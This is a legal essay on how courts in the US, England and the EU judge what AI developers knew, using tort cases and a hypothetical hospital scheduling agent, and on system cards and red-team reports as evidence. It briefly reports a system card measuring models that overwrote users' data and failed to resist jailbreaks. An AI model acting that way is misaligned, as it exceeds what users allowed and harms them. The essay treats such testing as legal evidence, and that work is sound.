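# System cards, red-team reports and safety frameworks as evidence of what AI developers knew

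## What negligence law asks about a developer's knowledge

When someone injured by an AI model sues its developer for negligence, the court has to work out what the developer knew when it released the model. Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. People can't guard against a danger they had no way of knowing about, so the claim depends heavily on what the developer knew, or should have known, before the injury.

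AI developers leave an unusual amount of evidence of what they knew. They test their models before release, publish some of the results in system cards (reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) and similar documents, and withhold others. How much this evidence proves depends on the legal test, which in the United States comes mostly from state court decisions. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Courts may also apply product liability to AI models in the future, and parts of it are stricter, but Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

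### Duty, breach, causation and damage

To win, a plaintiff has to prove four things, each to the civil standard of more likely than not.

Duty is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards people in the plaintiff's position. A judge decides whether a duty exists. According to Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, software developers usually have a duty to develop reliable software and a duty to give users adequate instructions for relying on it.

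A developer breaches its duty if it fails to take the care that a reasonable person in its position would take, so its sincere belief that it was being careful does not prove that it met the standard. Juries usually decide whether a breach occurred.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and that the two are connected closely enough for liability to be fair. Lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause.

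Damage means an actual injury of a kind that courts compensate. Bodily harm and property damage are the standard cases. Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss. A developer that recklessly releases a dangerous model has not committed negligence if the release causes no such injury.

Foreseeability, meaning what a reasonable person would have anticipated, is part of duty, breach and proximate cause, but plays a different role in each. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, reviews how American courts use it. When deciding duty, judges in most states ask whether the defendant could have foreseen harm, but they disagree about how specific the foresight must be. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case. Oregon courts in effect presume foreseeability, while Arizona and Wisconsin have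 dropped it from the duty question and leave it for the jury to consider later.

At the breach stage foreseeability is one side of a balance. The jury weighs how likely harm looked and how bad it could have been against the precautions open to the defendant. The usual formula bears the name of the American judge Learned Hand, and Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, discusses it as one of the tools courts could apply to AI. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

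B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. P is the probability as a reasonable developer would have judged it at the time, so new information can change the answer. Suppose a fix costs $200,000 and would prevent a death that a court values at $10 million. A developer with good reason to put the chance of that death at one in a thousand faces an expected loss of $10,000, and may reasonably leave the fix out. If a test in May raises the estimate to one in twenty, the expected loss is $500,000 and leaving it out is negligent. Juries seldom have figures this clean, but this is how a test result turns into evidence of breach.

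To decide proximate cause, the jury compares what happened with what the defendant should have foreseen. In 1983 a Connecticut court described the test as whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". Abungu notes that a plaintiff can still lose on proximate cause if the type of injury, the victim or the chain of events was unforeseeable.

### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and notice

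Abungu uses the example of a hospital that relies on an autonomous AI agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. We can vary this example by changing what happens in May, before the developer releases the agent in June and the patient dies in July.

If the developer's own testers ran the agent through a simulated week with too few operating rooms and saw it push urgent heart patients down the list, the developer had actual knowledge of that behavior, assuming the testers' knowledge counts as the company's.

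Or suppose nobody ran that test, but any competent developer of hospital scheduling software would have. A court will then treat the developer as knowing what a reasonable developer in its position would have known, which is called constructive knowledge. As a rough guide, Choi says that a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and that the standard is the same for an unpaid hobbyist as for a paid expert. But Choi does not expect the reasonable developer to keep up with cutting-edge research, especially where the field has not yet put it into practice.

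Suppose a hospital testing the agent emailed the developer in May to report that two urgent patients had moved down the list overnight, for no reason the staff could find. The email gives the developer notice, which is information that would lead a reasonable person to investigate or act, even without certainty. It does not prove a fault in the agent, since a clerk may have mistyped something. But a developer that ignored the email cannot use its own failure to investigate as a defense, and the parties will argue in court about what a proper investigation would have found. If it would have found nothing, the notice does not help the plaintiff much.

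Any one of these can support a claim. A plaintiff can show constructive knowledge without an email or test log from inside the company, since an expert witness can describe what the field knew. Internal documents can still add a great deal, partly because a developer with superior knowledge, meaning more than a reasonable developer would have had, may have to meet a higher standard of care.

### The rule against hindsight

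Courts try not to assume that the developer knew the agent could make this mistake just because everyone knows it after the patient's death. Abungu cites a 2012 Utah decision, *Jeffs v. West*, for the American rule that defendants are judged by what they knew or should have known at the time.

The best-known statement of the rule comes from an English case, *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In 1947, two men were paralysed from the waist down after an anaesthetist, Dr Graham, gave them spinal anaesthetics for minor operations. He had kept the sealed glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, to prevent infection. Phenol seeped in through invisible cracks and corroded the men's nerves. The Court of Appeal held that nobody had been negligent. Graham knew that phenol in a cracked ampoule would be extremely dangerous, and he examined every ampoule for cracks, but neither he nor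 competent anaesthetists in general knew in 1947 that a crack could be invisible. A textbook first drew the British profession's attention to the risk in 1951. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", but added that a hospital that continued the practice after the textbook's warning could hardly complain if a court found it negligent.

So the same way of storing ampoules was reasonable in 1947 and careless a few years later, only because of what doctors had learned in between. Likewise, in the hospital agent's case, a paper published in August that shows how scheduling agents fail in overbooked weeks is no evidence of what the developer should have known in June. If the paper had come out the previous year and become familiar in the field, it might be very good evidence.

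### Common practice and the state of the art

A developer may answer that it did what its competitors did, which helps but does not settle the case. The authority for this is an American case about tugboats. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York and lost two barges in a gale off New Jersey. A weather bureau had broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day, but the tugs missed them because their only receivers were the masters' private sets, which were out of order. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios.

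In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held a tug owner liable for not providing working radios, although tug owners did not generally supply them. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and that the courts have the last word. Strictly, the court found the tugs unseaworthy, a concept from shipping law, but American courts have long cited the case in negligence claims. The tugs' masters did not know what weather was coming, but the owner was still liable because a working radio was cheap and would have let them find out. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips an affordable test would struggle to plead ignorance of what the test would have revealed, even if its rivals skip it too.

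*Roe* and *The T.J. Hooper* differ on how much it matters that others took an extra precaution. In *Roe*, some hospitals dyed their phenol a deep colour, which would have made any leak into an ampoule obvious, but the English judges refused to infer negligence from that alone. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand was much readier to hold that the tug company with radios was right and the others were too slack. The most likely explanation is that every tug owner knew about storms, whereas Graham had no reason to think that a careful inspection would miss anything. If so, a rival's extra test counts against a developer mainly where the developer already had reason to worry about the danger it detects.

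The state-of-the-art defence differs from an appeal to common practice. A defendant who relies on it argues that it could not have discovered or removed the risk even with the best knowledge and safety methods available at the time. The tug owner could not have argued this, since anyone could buy a radio. In a negligence case, the defence serves as evidence that there was no breach. It requires more than the law usually does, because a developer can fall short of the best available methods and still have acted reasonably.

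Choi suggests that, while AI methods are changing so fast, the standard for doctors and lawyers is arguably a better fit than Hand's approach. Doctors and lawyers are liable only if they depart from an established custom of their profession. Under that standard, a developer could defend itself by pointing to a recognised school of practice, even a minority one, and whether the whole industry had lagged would be largely irrelevant.

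### The dispute over unpredictable behaviour

Suppose the developer of the hospital agent tested it properly and found nothing. After the death, the developer argues that the error came from an interaction between the agent's planning and this hospital's data, that nobody had seen it before, and that no reasonable developer could have predicted it. Abungu expects developers to argue this, and they would have some academic support. Yavar Bathaee asked in 2018 how a court could expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system's own builders could not. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that if nobody can forecast how a system might fail, nobody can know which tests and safeguards would have been enough.

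Some scholars reply that a developer need only have foreseen the general kind of harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, asks courts to adopt a "capacious concept of foreseeability" when deciding proximate cause. According to Abungu, Herbosch would allow liability wherever a reasonable developer could foresee the category of harm. Choi likewise treats the precise manner of injury as unimportant. Older cases support this view. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it hit a passenger in a second crash, and the court held the injury foreseeable. In 1938 a New York court reached the same conclusion about a bystander killed by a stone that came loose when a taxi hit a building. The stone fell later, while workers were removing the taxi.

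Courts have not yet settled how to apply this to AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, call foreseeability "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" that judges sometimes use to block claims they think undesirable for other reasons. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let several claims proceed in 2025, partly on allegations about foreseeability. As the law firm Jones Walker notes, the court did not rule on the merits, and the companies later agreed to settle. A California statute prevents defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though plaintiffs still have to prove negligence.

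The reply that a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm, not how it happens, is strong on duty and proximate cause but weaker on breach, as *Roe* shows. Graham foresaw the right kind of harm, phenol in a patient's spine, and still won, because Graham's precaution addressed the only way anyone then thought it could happen. An AI developer could make the same argument about a thorough testing programme. But Graham reasonably believed that inspection dealt with the danger, and a developer cannot claim the same about testing if it knows its agent may fail in ways it cannot list. The developer can also take precautions that do not depend on predicting how the agent will fail, such as requiring a nurse to approve any change to an urgent patient's place.

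Abungu argues that an AI system's unpredictability should count against its developer. Engineers make what Abungu calls abstraction choices when they define a problem by its inputs and outputs and ignore the rest, as the designer of a coffee machine ignores where the water comes from. Developers use large neural networks because these perform better than simpler designs that people can follow. When they train a model by reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and leave the model to learn how to obtain it. The opacity and autonomy therefore result from decisions developers made to improve performance, and in Abungu's view it would be unfair to let them avoid liability on those grounds. Abungu compares this to cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose conduct had deprived the plaintiff of evidence.

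The argument works better for autonomy than for opacity. Developers decide how much an agent may do without asking anyone. But Abungu's more transparent alternatives include decision trees and rule-based systems, and nobody knows how to build a capable general-purpose agent from those. Often the only real alternative is not to build the agent, and a rule that faults developers for building it at all comes close to strict liability, which is liability without fault. Abungu has a good answer to the objection that the whole industry builds models this way, which is that an industry's usual practice can itself be negligent, as Hand held in the tug owner's case.

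Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury, not financial loss, and only agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. In those cases, judges would accept at the duty stage that injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction is foreseeable. The dead patient's family would no longer risk losing before trial for failing to show that this particular scheduling error was predictable. The jury would still decide breach and proximate cause. It is uncertain how many cases this would change, since Choi describes duty as a non-issue in most negligence claims. The families it did help would still have to prove that the developer was careless given what it knew, or should have known, in June.

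## When private knowledge raises the standard of care

A developer that tests more than its competitors will sometimes know about a danger that a reasonable developer would have missed. Suppose the hospital agent's developer found the scheduling fault with a test that a reasonable developer wouldn't have thought to run. An expert witness on what the field knew in June can't help the patient's family, because the field didn't know about the fault. The family needs a rule that judges the developer by what the developer itself knew.

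### The superior-knowledge rule in American law

The usual statement of that rule is section 12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, writes Restatements to summarise the law of the states. State courts often adopt them but don't have to. Under section 12, if someone has more skill or knowledge than most people, the jury considers that as one of the circumstances in deciding whether the person was reasonably careful. According to an official comment, the standard is still reasonable care.

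The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015) shows how a defendant's specialist knowledge can raise the standard of care at trial. Ronald Dakter was turning left when his car collided with a 65-foot truck driven by Dale Cavallino, who had 31 years' experience. Expert witnesses told the jury what professional truck drivers know, for instance that an empty trailer takes longer to stop and that drivers should cut their speed by a third on a wet road. The judge then told the jury to measure Cavallino against a reasonable truck driver with a commercial licence. The jury put 65% of the fault on Cavallino and assessed total damages for Dakter and his wife at about $1.16 million.

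Cavallino appealed, arguing that the judge had held him to a higher standard than the other driver. The Supreme Court disagreed. Both drivers owed ordinary care, but what ordinary care requires depends on the circumstances, including what a driver knows. Quoting a textbook by Dan Dobbs and others, the court said a judge may tell jurors that a reasonable person uses any special knowledge they have, but not that a person with such knowledge owes a higher standard of care.

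The court also separated two rules that the lawyers in the case had treated as one. The first requires people who practise a trade to use the knowledge that a reasonable member of the trade would have. This is a form of constructive knowledge, so the rule applies even to a driver who did not learn what the training taught. The second, the superior-knowledge rule, concerns what a particular person actually knows. Both rules can apply at once, so a doctor who knows more than other doctors must use the extra knowledge when treating patients. A developer that has found a failure its rivals have not found is in the same position.

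It is not obvious that software development counts as a trade for this purpose. Hackett's *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin* cites a 2009 decision in which the state's court of appeals held that computer consultants are not professionals under malpractice law, partly because the state does not license them. But the *Dakter* court applied the trade rule to any occupation that needs acquired learning and special training, and gave plumbers and blacksmiths as examples. AI developers would have trouble arguing that their work needs less learning and training than those trades.

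Chief Justice Roggensack thought the instruction was wrong, though harmless, because everyone on a public road should meet the same standard. In Roggensack's view, special skill matters only in settings that demand it, such as surgery or legal practice. Justice Ziegler, with Justice Gableman, accepted the instruction only because Cavallino was driving a truck at the time, and warned that the textbooks the court quoted go further than Wisconsin law. Neither opinion helps an AI developer much, because the developer's special knowledge is about the product that injured the plaintiff, and the developer gained it while building that product.

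Hackett, who writes for defence lawyers, makes the more basic criticism that the rule seems to have the effect of a higher standard, whatever the court calls it. Hackett also doubts the precedent. The *Dakter* court traced the rule to a 1931 case, *Osborne v. Montgomery*, and quoted a sentence from it on people with superior knowledge. It left out the end of that sentence, which said that the 1931 court's model instruction on ordinary care would not apply to such people. Hackett reads the omitted words as a sign that the 1931 court thought these people owed more than ordinary care.

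Hackett is right about the effect, since the same driving can be careful in one person and careless in another who knows more. The omitted words are weaker evidence, because the 1931 model instruction told jurors to assume an ordinary person's knowledge and so would have been wrong for an expert even if the duty was the same. Under the court's label, the plaintiff can't win just by proving that the developer knew more than others. The plaintiff has to show that a reasonable developer with that knowledge would have acted differently, and sometimes a reasonable developer would have acted the same way.

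### How one internal figure changes the calculation

Private knowledge matters most when it changes the probability in Learned Hand's formula. Section 3 of the same Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists the formula's three factors without putting them in an equation.

Suppose a developer's assistant will handle 100 million sessions next year. Each failure of a certain kind costs the people it injures $50,000, and a $2 million safeguard could prevent these failures. The estimated failure rate is one in 10 million sessions based on published research, but one in 100,000 based on the developer's own unpublished tests.

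| Estimate | Expected failures | Expected loss | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: 1 in 10 million | 10 | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Internal: 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | $50 million | $2 million |

A competitor that has only the public estimate can reasonably leave the safeguard out, but the developer with the internal figure can't, because it would save $2 million at an expected cost to other people of $50 million.

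The internal figure doesn't need to be very accurate. The safeguard pays for itself once it prevents 40 failures, or one in every 2.5 million sessions, so it would still do so if the tests had overstated the failure rate by a factor of 25. If the internal rate is right, the safeguard would be worth buying even if it stopped only 4% of failures.

An uncertain finding can be enough to require action when the possible loss is large and the remedy is cheap. The developer may object that it did not believe its own tests, perhaps because the testers used strange prompts that ordinary users would never type. But even if it gave the internal figure only a 10% chance of being right and otherwise trusted the public one, the expected loss would be 10% of $50 million plus 90% of $0.5 million, or $5.45 million, still well over the price of the safeguard. The developer could justify leaving the safeguard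 out only if it put the chance below about 3%.

With different numbers, the developer might not be negligent. If the only remedy were to withdraw a product worth $200 million a year to its users, a $50 million expected loss would not by itself make it negligent to keep offering the product, though the developer might still have to warn people. A jury would also want to know who bears the risk and whether they accepted it, which the calculation does not include.

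### Whether the rule punishes firms for knowing more

The rule seems unfair when we compare the two companies. Both sold the same kind of assistant, left out the same safeguard, and injured people, but only the company that tested its assistant is liable. That company would have done better in court if it had taken less interest in safety.

The law doesn't penalise the developer for running the tests. The developer is liable because it knew about an expected $50 million of harm and chose not to spend the $2 million that would have avoided liability. The injured people would also find it odd if the developer could excuse itself by pointing to its competitors' ignorance. A competitor that skipped the tests may be liable too, since a jury may find that a reasonable company would have run them. The superior-knowledge rule changes the outcome only for findings that a reasonable amount of testing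 would have missed.

A lawyer for the developer might say that the reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company can foresee all this when it sets its test budget. That is a question about incentives, and it depends on how strong the duty to test is. As an argument about fairness after the injury, the reply seems right. English judges have considered the same argument in more detail and disagreed about what kind of knowledge should count.

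### The English test in *Stokes*

The English rule comes from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968). Mr Stokes died of cancer after years of leaning over machines that soaked his clothes in mineral oil. The factory's doctor knew the oil could cause this cancer but neither warned the workers nor arranged regular examinations, and the court held the employer liable.

Courts still use Mr Justice Swanwick's statement of how to judge an employer. An employer may follow a recognised general practice that has long continued without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date and not be too slow to apply what it learns. An employer that actually has "greater than average knowledge of the risks" may have to take more than average precautions. The employer must also weigh the risk against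 the cost of a precaution, much as in Hand's formula, and consider how well the precaution would work.

In a 1984 case about deafness among shipyard workers, Mr Justice Mustill cautioned that although employers must keep up to date, courts should be slow to blame an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow". If a risk was generally seen as an unavoidable part of an industry, an employer isn't negligent for sharing that view until knowledge or attitudes change.

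### Noise in the knitting mills

The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) applied the *Stokes* test to companies that knew different amounts about the same risk. Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory, where for 18 years the noise averaged about 85 decibels over a working day and slightly damaged her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice set the limit at 90 decibels, about three times the sound energy of 85. It included a warning that keeping to the limit would not remove all risk, because some people's ears are more vulnerable than others'.

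Employers had no excuse for thinking that 85 decibels was harmless to everyone. The dispute was about when relying on the code stopped being reasonable. In 1982 the European Commission proposed protection from 85 decibels, then withdrew it after industry objected. European governments agreed a milder version in 1986, the British authorities consulted on it in 1987 and 1988, and new regulations took effect on 1 January 1990.

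The trial judge, Judge Inglis, heard seven test claims against four companies and found that two of the companies had understood the risk years before the others. One was Courtaulds, a large textile group whose lawyers and medical officer circulated a memorandum in early 1983 strongly recommending hearing protectors for workers exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. Courtaulds had also lobbied against the 1982 proposal because of the cost, without arguing that the noise was harmless, and the judge treated this as evidence of what it knew. An AI developer's submissions to regulators could also be evidence of what it knew.

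The other was Pretty Polly, which made hosiery. In December 1982 someone in its work studies department wrote a memorandum with a table of the risk of hearing damage. The risk after 40 years was 10% at 85 decibels and 21% at 90. The writer added that a company wanting no risk would have to limit exposure to 80 decibels.

Judge Inglis held that both companies knew enough by the beginning of 1983 to need to act, and gave them two years to do it. For average employers, the two years began only when the consultation made the terms of the European directive generally known. The Court of Appeal changed most of the dates, but the Supreme Court restored them by three to two.

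| Court | Average employers liable in negligence from | Better-informed employers liable from | Time allowed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge (2007) | 1 January 1990 (Quantum, Guy Warwick) | Beginning of 1985 (Courtaulds, Pretty Polly) | Two years |
| Court of Appeal (2009) | January 1988 (Guy Warwick) | Late 1983 (Courtaulds, Pretty Polly, Quantum) | Six to nine months |
| Supreme Court (2011) | 1 January 1990 (Quantum, Guy Warwick) | Beginning of 1985 (Courtaulds, Pretty Polly) | Two years |

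The Court of Appeal moved Quantum, which had taken on the liabilities of Mrs Baker's employer, into the better-informed group because its risk manager had known about the 1982 proposal. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's view that hearing about a proposal did not give the company a better understanding of the danger than most employers had. (The Court of Appeal had also held the employers liable from January 1978 under a factory safety statute, and the Supreme Court reversed that too.)

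Nobody collected damages for the extra five years. Mrs Baker's employer was in the average group, so she lost. The claimants against the two better-informed companies had not proved that noise at work had damaged their hearing. The earlier date still mattered to other workers at those companies who might sue.

### Fresh knowledge and a different opinion

Judge Inglis admitted that it was "not attractive" to leave companies with safety departments worse off than ignorant ones, but thought this followed from a test based on what each employer understood. Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment in the Supreme Court, disagreed. Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had looked at public information and decided earlier than most that something ought to be done. They had no secret data, and the figures in Pretty Polly's table came from an international standard that anyone could buy. Lord Mance thought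 the trial judge had blamed them for acting on their own but not going far enough.

Lord Mance accepted that companies should face liability earlier where their extra resources or diligence give them "relevant fresh knowledge". He objected to holding a company liable because it had a stricter opinion about facts that everyone could have known.

Lord Dyson would still have kept the trial judge's distinction. He thought it was enough that, by early 1983, the two companies had looked into the problem and concluded that the 90-decibel limit was no longer acceptable. Lord Saville agreed with the reasons of both Lord Mance and Lord Dyson without addressing the conflict between them. The two dissenters, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, would have held employers in general liable from the late 1970s. Lord Mance therefore had no majority on this point, and the trial judge's dates for the two companies stood.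 This makes the case weak authority for saying that English law penalises a company merely for becoming concerned about a risk earlier than others.

For AI developers, the difference between the two judges could decide which internal documents matter. Suppose a safety team reads the published research and writes that the industry is too relaxed about a certain risk. That memorandum could bring forward the date from which its employer is liable under Lord Dyson's approach, but not under Lord Mance's. If the team instead runs its own tests and finds a failure rate 100 times the published one, both judges would count the result as fresh knowledge. Most findings from a developer's unreleased model will be fresh knowledge in this sense, because nobody outside the company could have made them. Lord Mance's approach seems to me more persuasive on pure opinions, since an employee's view that more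 should be done is often one side of an ordinary disagreement. However, a senior manager's settled conclusion that a practice is unacceptable is harder to discount.

<br>

Private knowledge can also shorten the time a company has to act. Even if Lord Mance had won the argument about the two companies, he would have given Courtaulds less time than the average employers. By mid-1984 Courtaulds had surveyed its factories and knew which workshops were too loud, so nine months would have been enough to finish the remaining work. If the invented developer's 100 million sessions are spread evenly over the year and the safeguard takes three months to build, about 250 of the 1,000 expected failures would happen before it was ready. People injured in those months would have to argue that the developer should have warned them, restricted the product or paused it in the meantime.

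*Baker* is friendlier to defendants than *The T.J. Hooper*. Old Square Chambers notes that the trial judge found hearing protection was neither difficult nor expensive to provide. On Hand's approach, an employer would have struggled to justify refusing a cheap precaution against a known risk of deafness, whatever other mills did. The English majority let average employers rely on the code because it was official, clear and written by experts. Lord Dyson said that following a code would not be a defence in some cases, such as where heavy lobbying had weakened it or it had fallen behind the science. A developer that relies on an industry standard it helped to write should expect questions about whether lobbying weakened the standard and whether it is out of date.

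### Product liability and the expert manufacturer

If a court treats an AI model as a product, the plaintiff may be able to sue for failure to warn without proving negligence. Knowledge still matters, but the minimum expected of the developer is higher. The leading case is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Clarence Borel developed asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) and mesothelioma (a cancer) after installing insulation containing asbestos for 33 years. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert in their own products. They must test their products and keep up with scientific discoveries, and the law presumes that they know what those discoveries reveal. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's 1973 summary, information about the dangers of asbestos had been public for over 30 years.

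Choi's reasonable developer, who does not have to follow cutting-edge research, would fall short of this standard. An expert manufacturer of AI models could hardly claim to have missed a well-known line of papers on how those models fail.

The California Supreme Court made a limit of the expert standard explicit in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). Anderson, another worker with an asbestos-related illness, argued that a manufacturer's ignorance was irrelevant in a strict liability case. The court rejected this argument because holding manufacturers liable for unknowable dangers would in effect make them insurers of everyone who used their products. It allowed manufacturers to show that a risk was neither known nor knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when they made and sold the product. New Jersey's highest court had taken the opposite view for asbestos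 in 1982.

If a developer's own testers have found a danger, it counts as "known" under the phrase "known or knowable", even if no outsider could have found it. A private finding that reassures the developer helps it less. The California court gave the example of a manufacturer whose own tests contradict the rest of the field. The manufacturer might reasonably decide that no warning is necessary, and so defeat a negligence claim, but it could still be strictly liable for not warning of a risk known to science.

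### What the asbestos makers' letters added

Borel won without any secret documents. Lawyers in another case obtained the most damaging ones in 1977, among papers that Sumner Simpson, president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan, had kept since the 1930s. In 1935 the editor of a trade magazine had asked to publish something about asbestosis. Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, America's largest asbestos manufacturer, that the less anyone said about asbestos the better. Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible.

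The companies also had private research. In 1936 several of them paid for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York, on terms that let them own the results and decide what to publish. The laboratory's director later found tumours in mice that had breathed asbestos, but the report eventually published omitted this finding.

The letters in these papers were evidence of what named executives knew and of their decision to keep it quiet, whereas medical journals could prove only what a manufacturer should have known. That helped plaintiffs answer the claim that nobody had understood the danger at the time. It also supported punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate the victim, and which usually require something worse than carelessness. In 1986 New Jersey's highest court upheld punitive damages against Johns-Manville on evidence that it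 had known of the danger since the 1930s and had chosen to withhold that knowledge.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because developers publish a good deal about how their models misbehave, whereas the asbestos companies concealed a disease that was already killing people. A developer that leaves a result out of a system card because it is preliminary, or because it would help attackers, has not done what Simpson and Brown did. The papers are most relevant to a developer that finds a serious danger to its users, leaves it out of what it publishes and records a commercial reason for the omission.

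### The development-risk defence in the European Union

Since the 1980s, EU law has made producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. Article 7(e) of the 1985 Product Liability Directive gives them a defence, known as the development-risk defence. A producer is not liable if it proves that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for the defect to be discovered.

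The main authority is *Commission v United Kingdom* (case C-300/95), which the European Court of Justice decided in 1997. Under the British statute, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products might have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission complained that this turned strict liability back into negligence. The court dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British judges would apply the statute that way. It explained that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge at the time, whatever the industry's usual practice. The test is objective, so what the particular producer actually knew is irrelevant. But the knowledge must have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, the court's adviser, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal that nobody outside the region reads. A European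 producer might not have to know about that research.

A developer could argue that its unpublished test results are not part of the objective state of knowledge because no one else had access to them, and that its private awareness is irrelevant, as the court has said. In a 2001 case about infected blood, an English judge gave this argument some support by suggesting that research kept inside one company's laboratory might count as inaccessible.

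The argument works for the developer's competitors, who could not see the results. Applied to the developer itself, it would absurdly let a company find a defect, say nothing, and then prove in court that nobody could have found it. It also conflicts with the wording of the defence, which requires the producer to prove that the defect was not discoverable. A developer that found the defect in May, using methods available in May, has shown that it was discoverable. The Court of Justice did not decide this point in 1997, but I expect a court would reject the defence in such a case, and a cautious developer should assume the same.

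The case would be harder if the developer could detect the defect only with its own secret technique, because no one else would have had access to the method either.

The new Directive 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Article 11 keeps the defence and describes the state of knowledge as "objective". The preamble repeats that the producer's actual knowledge is not the test, so it is still unclear how the defence treats unpublished research. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances.

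The new version changes the period that counts. Under the 1985 directive, what mattered was whether science could reveal the defect when the producer put the product into circulation. Under article 11, the manufacturer must also show that the defect stayed undiscoverable for as long as the product was within its control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and keeps updating it may have that control for years. If its engineers could have discovered the defect in September, showing that nobody could have found it at the June launch will not protect the developer from a claim over an injury in October.

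## Which documents to collect and who must publish them

In the hospital example, the patient's family will want to show what the agent's developer knew before June. Emails and test logs may prove this best, but the family can't see them until the lawsuit reaches discovery, the court process for obtaining documents and testimony from another party. Published documents are available from the first day, and they help a lawyer decide which unpublished ones to ask for. If the agent runs on another company's model, the family should collect that company's documents too, because the agent's developer could have read them before launch.

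| Document | Who writes it | When | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card or model card | The developer | At release, sometimes with later updates | California requires some of the contents |
| Red-team or outside evaluator's report | Testers inside or outside the company | Before release, or after an incident | Not in full |
| Safety framework | The developer | Usually revised every year or so | Yes, for the largest developers in California |
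| Periodic risk report | The developer | Every few months | California requires a confidential summary on internal use |
| Incident report | The developer, the victim or outside investigators | Days to months afterwards | Only for a narrow class of incidents |
| Risk factors in securities filings | The company's executives and lawyers | Yearly, with quarterly updates | Yes, for most companies listed in the US |

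### System cards and their later versions

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model should attach a model card, a short document describing its intended uses, its limits and how well it works for different groups of people. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces what companies did with the idea. In 2022 Meta pointed out that a product may combine many models with ranking rules and an interface, so it published a prototype "system card" on how Instagram orders its feed. OpenAI used the name for its 2023 account of GPT-4's dangers, after more than fifty experts had helped test the model. Anthropic also adopted the term, and the documents grew as companies tied them to their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind still calls its versions model cards, so a search for "system card" will miss them.

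OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is typical of recent, long system cards. It covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and reports how often they produced forbidden content, overwrote users' data, failed to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) and answered medical questions well. It also describes OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and the safeguards the company added as a result.

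System cards usually leave out raw material such as full transcripts, most of the test prompts and any internal argument about whether to release the model. OpenAI admitted in the GPT-4 card that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations were incomplete. Samadi's main criticism is that fluent prose can make a safety conclusion look firmer than the evidence justifies. That evidence may be one narrow benchmark or a threshold the company set for itself.

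A system card can also cover less than its title suggests. OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.6 would produce forbidden content, but it did this only for the Sol model and with text-only conversations. Someone injured after sending a photograph to Luna would learn little from that forecast.

Lawyers should save every version of a card with its date. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026 and on 3 August added a passage about GPT-Red, an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses. If a user was injured on 20 July, the August passage doesn't show that the public had the information before the injury, though OpenAI may have had the results earlier. Scores for older models can also mislead, because OpenAI takes them from recent snapshots and cautions that they may differ from the figures in earlier cards. To find out what OpenAI reported about GPT-5.5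 when it launched, a lawyer needs the GPT-5.5 card.

### Red-team and outside evaluators' reports

A red-team report records how testers tried to make a model fail, which attempts worked and sometimes what the testers recommended. The developer often publishes only a paragraph or two of this in the system card, and the developer or the testers keep the full report. A lawyer who finds an evaluator named in the card should ask both the evaluator and the developer for the full report.

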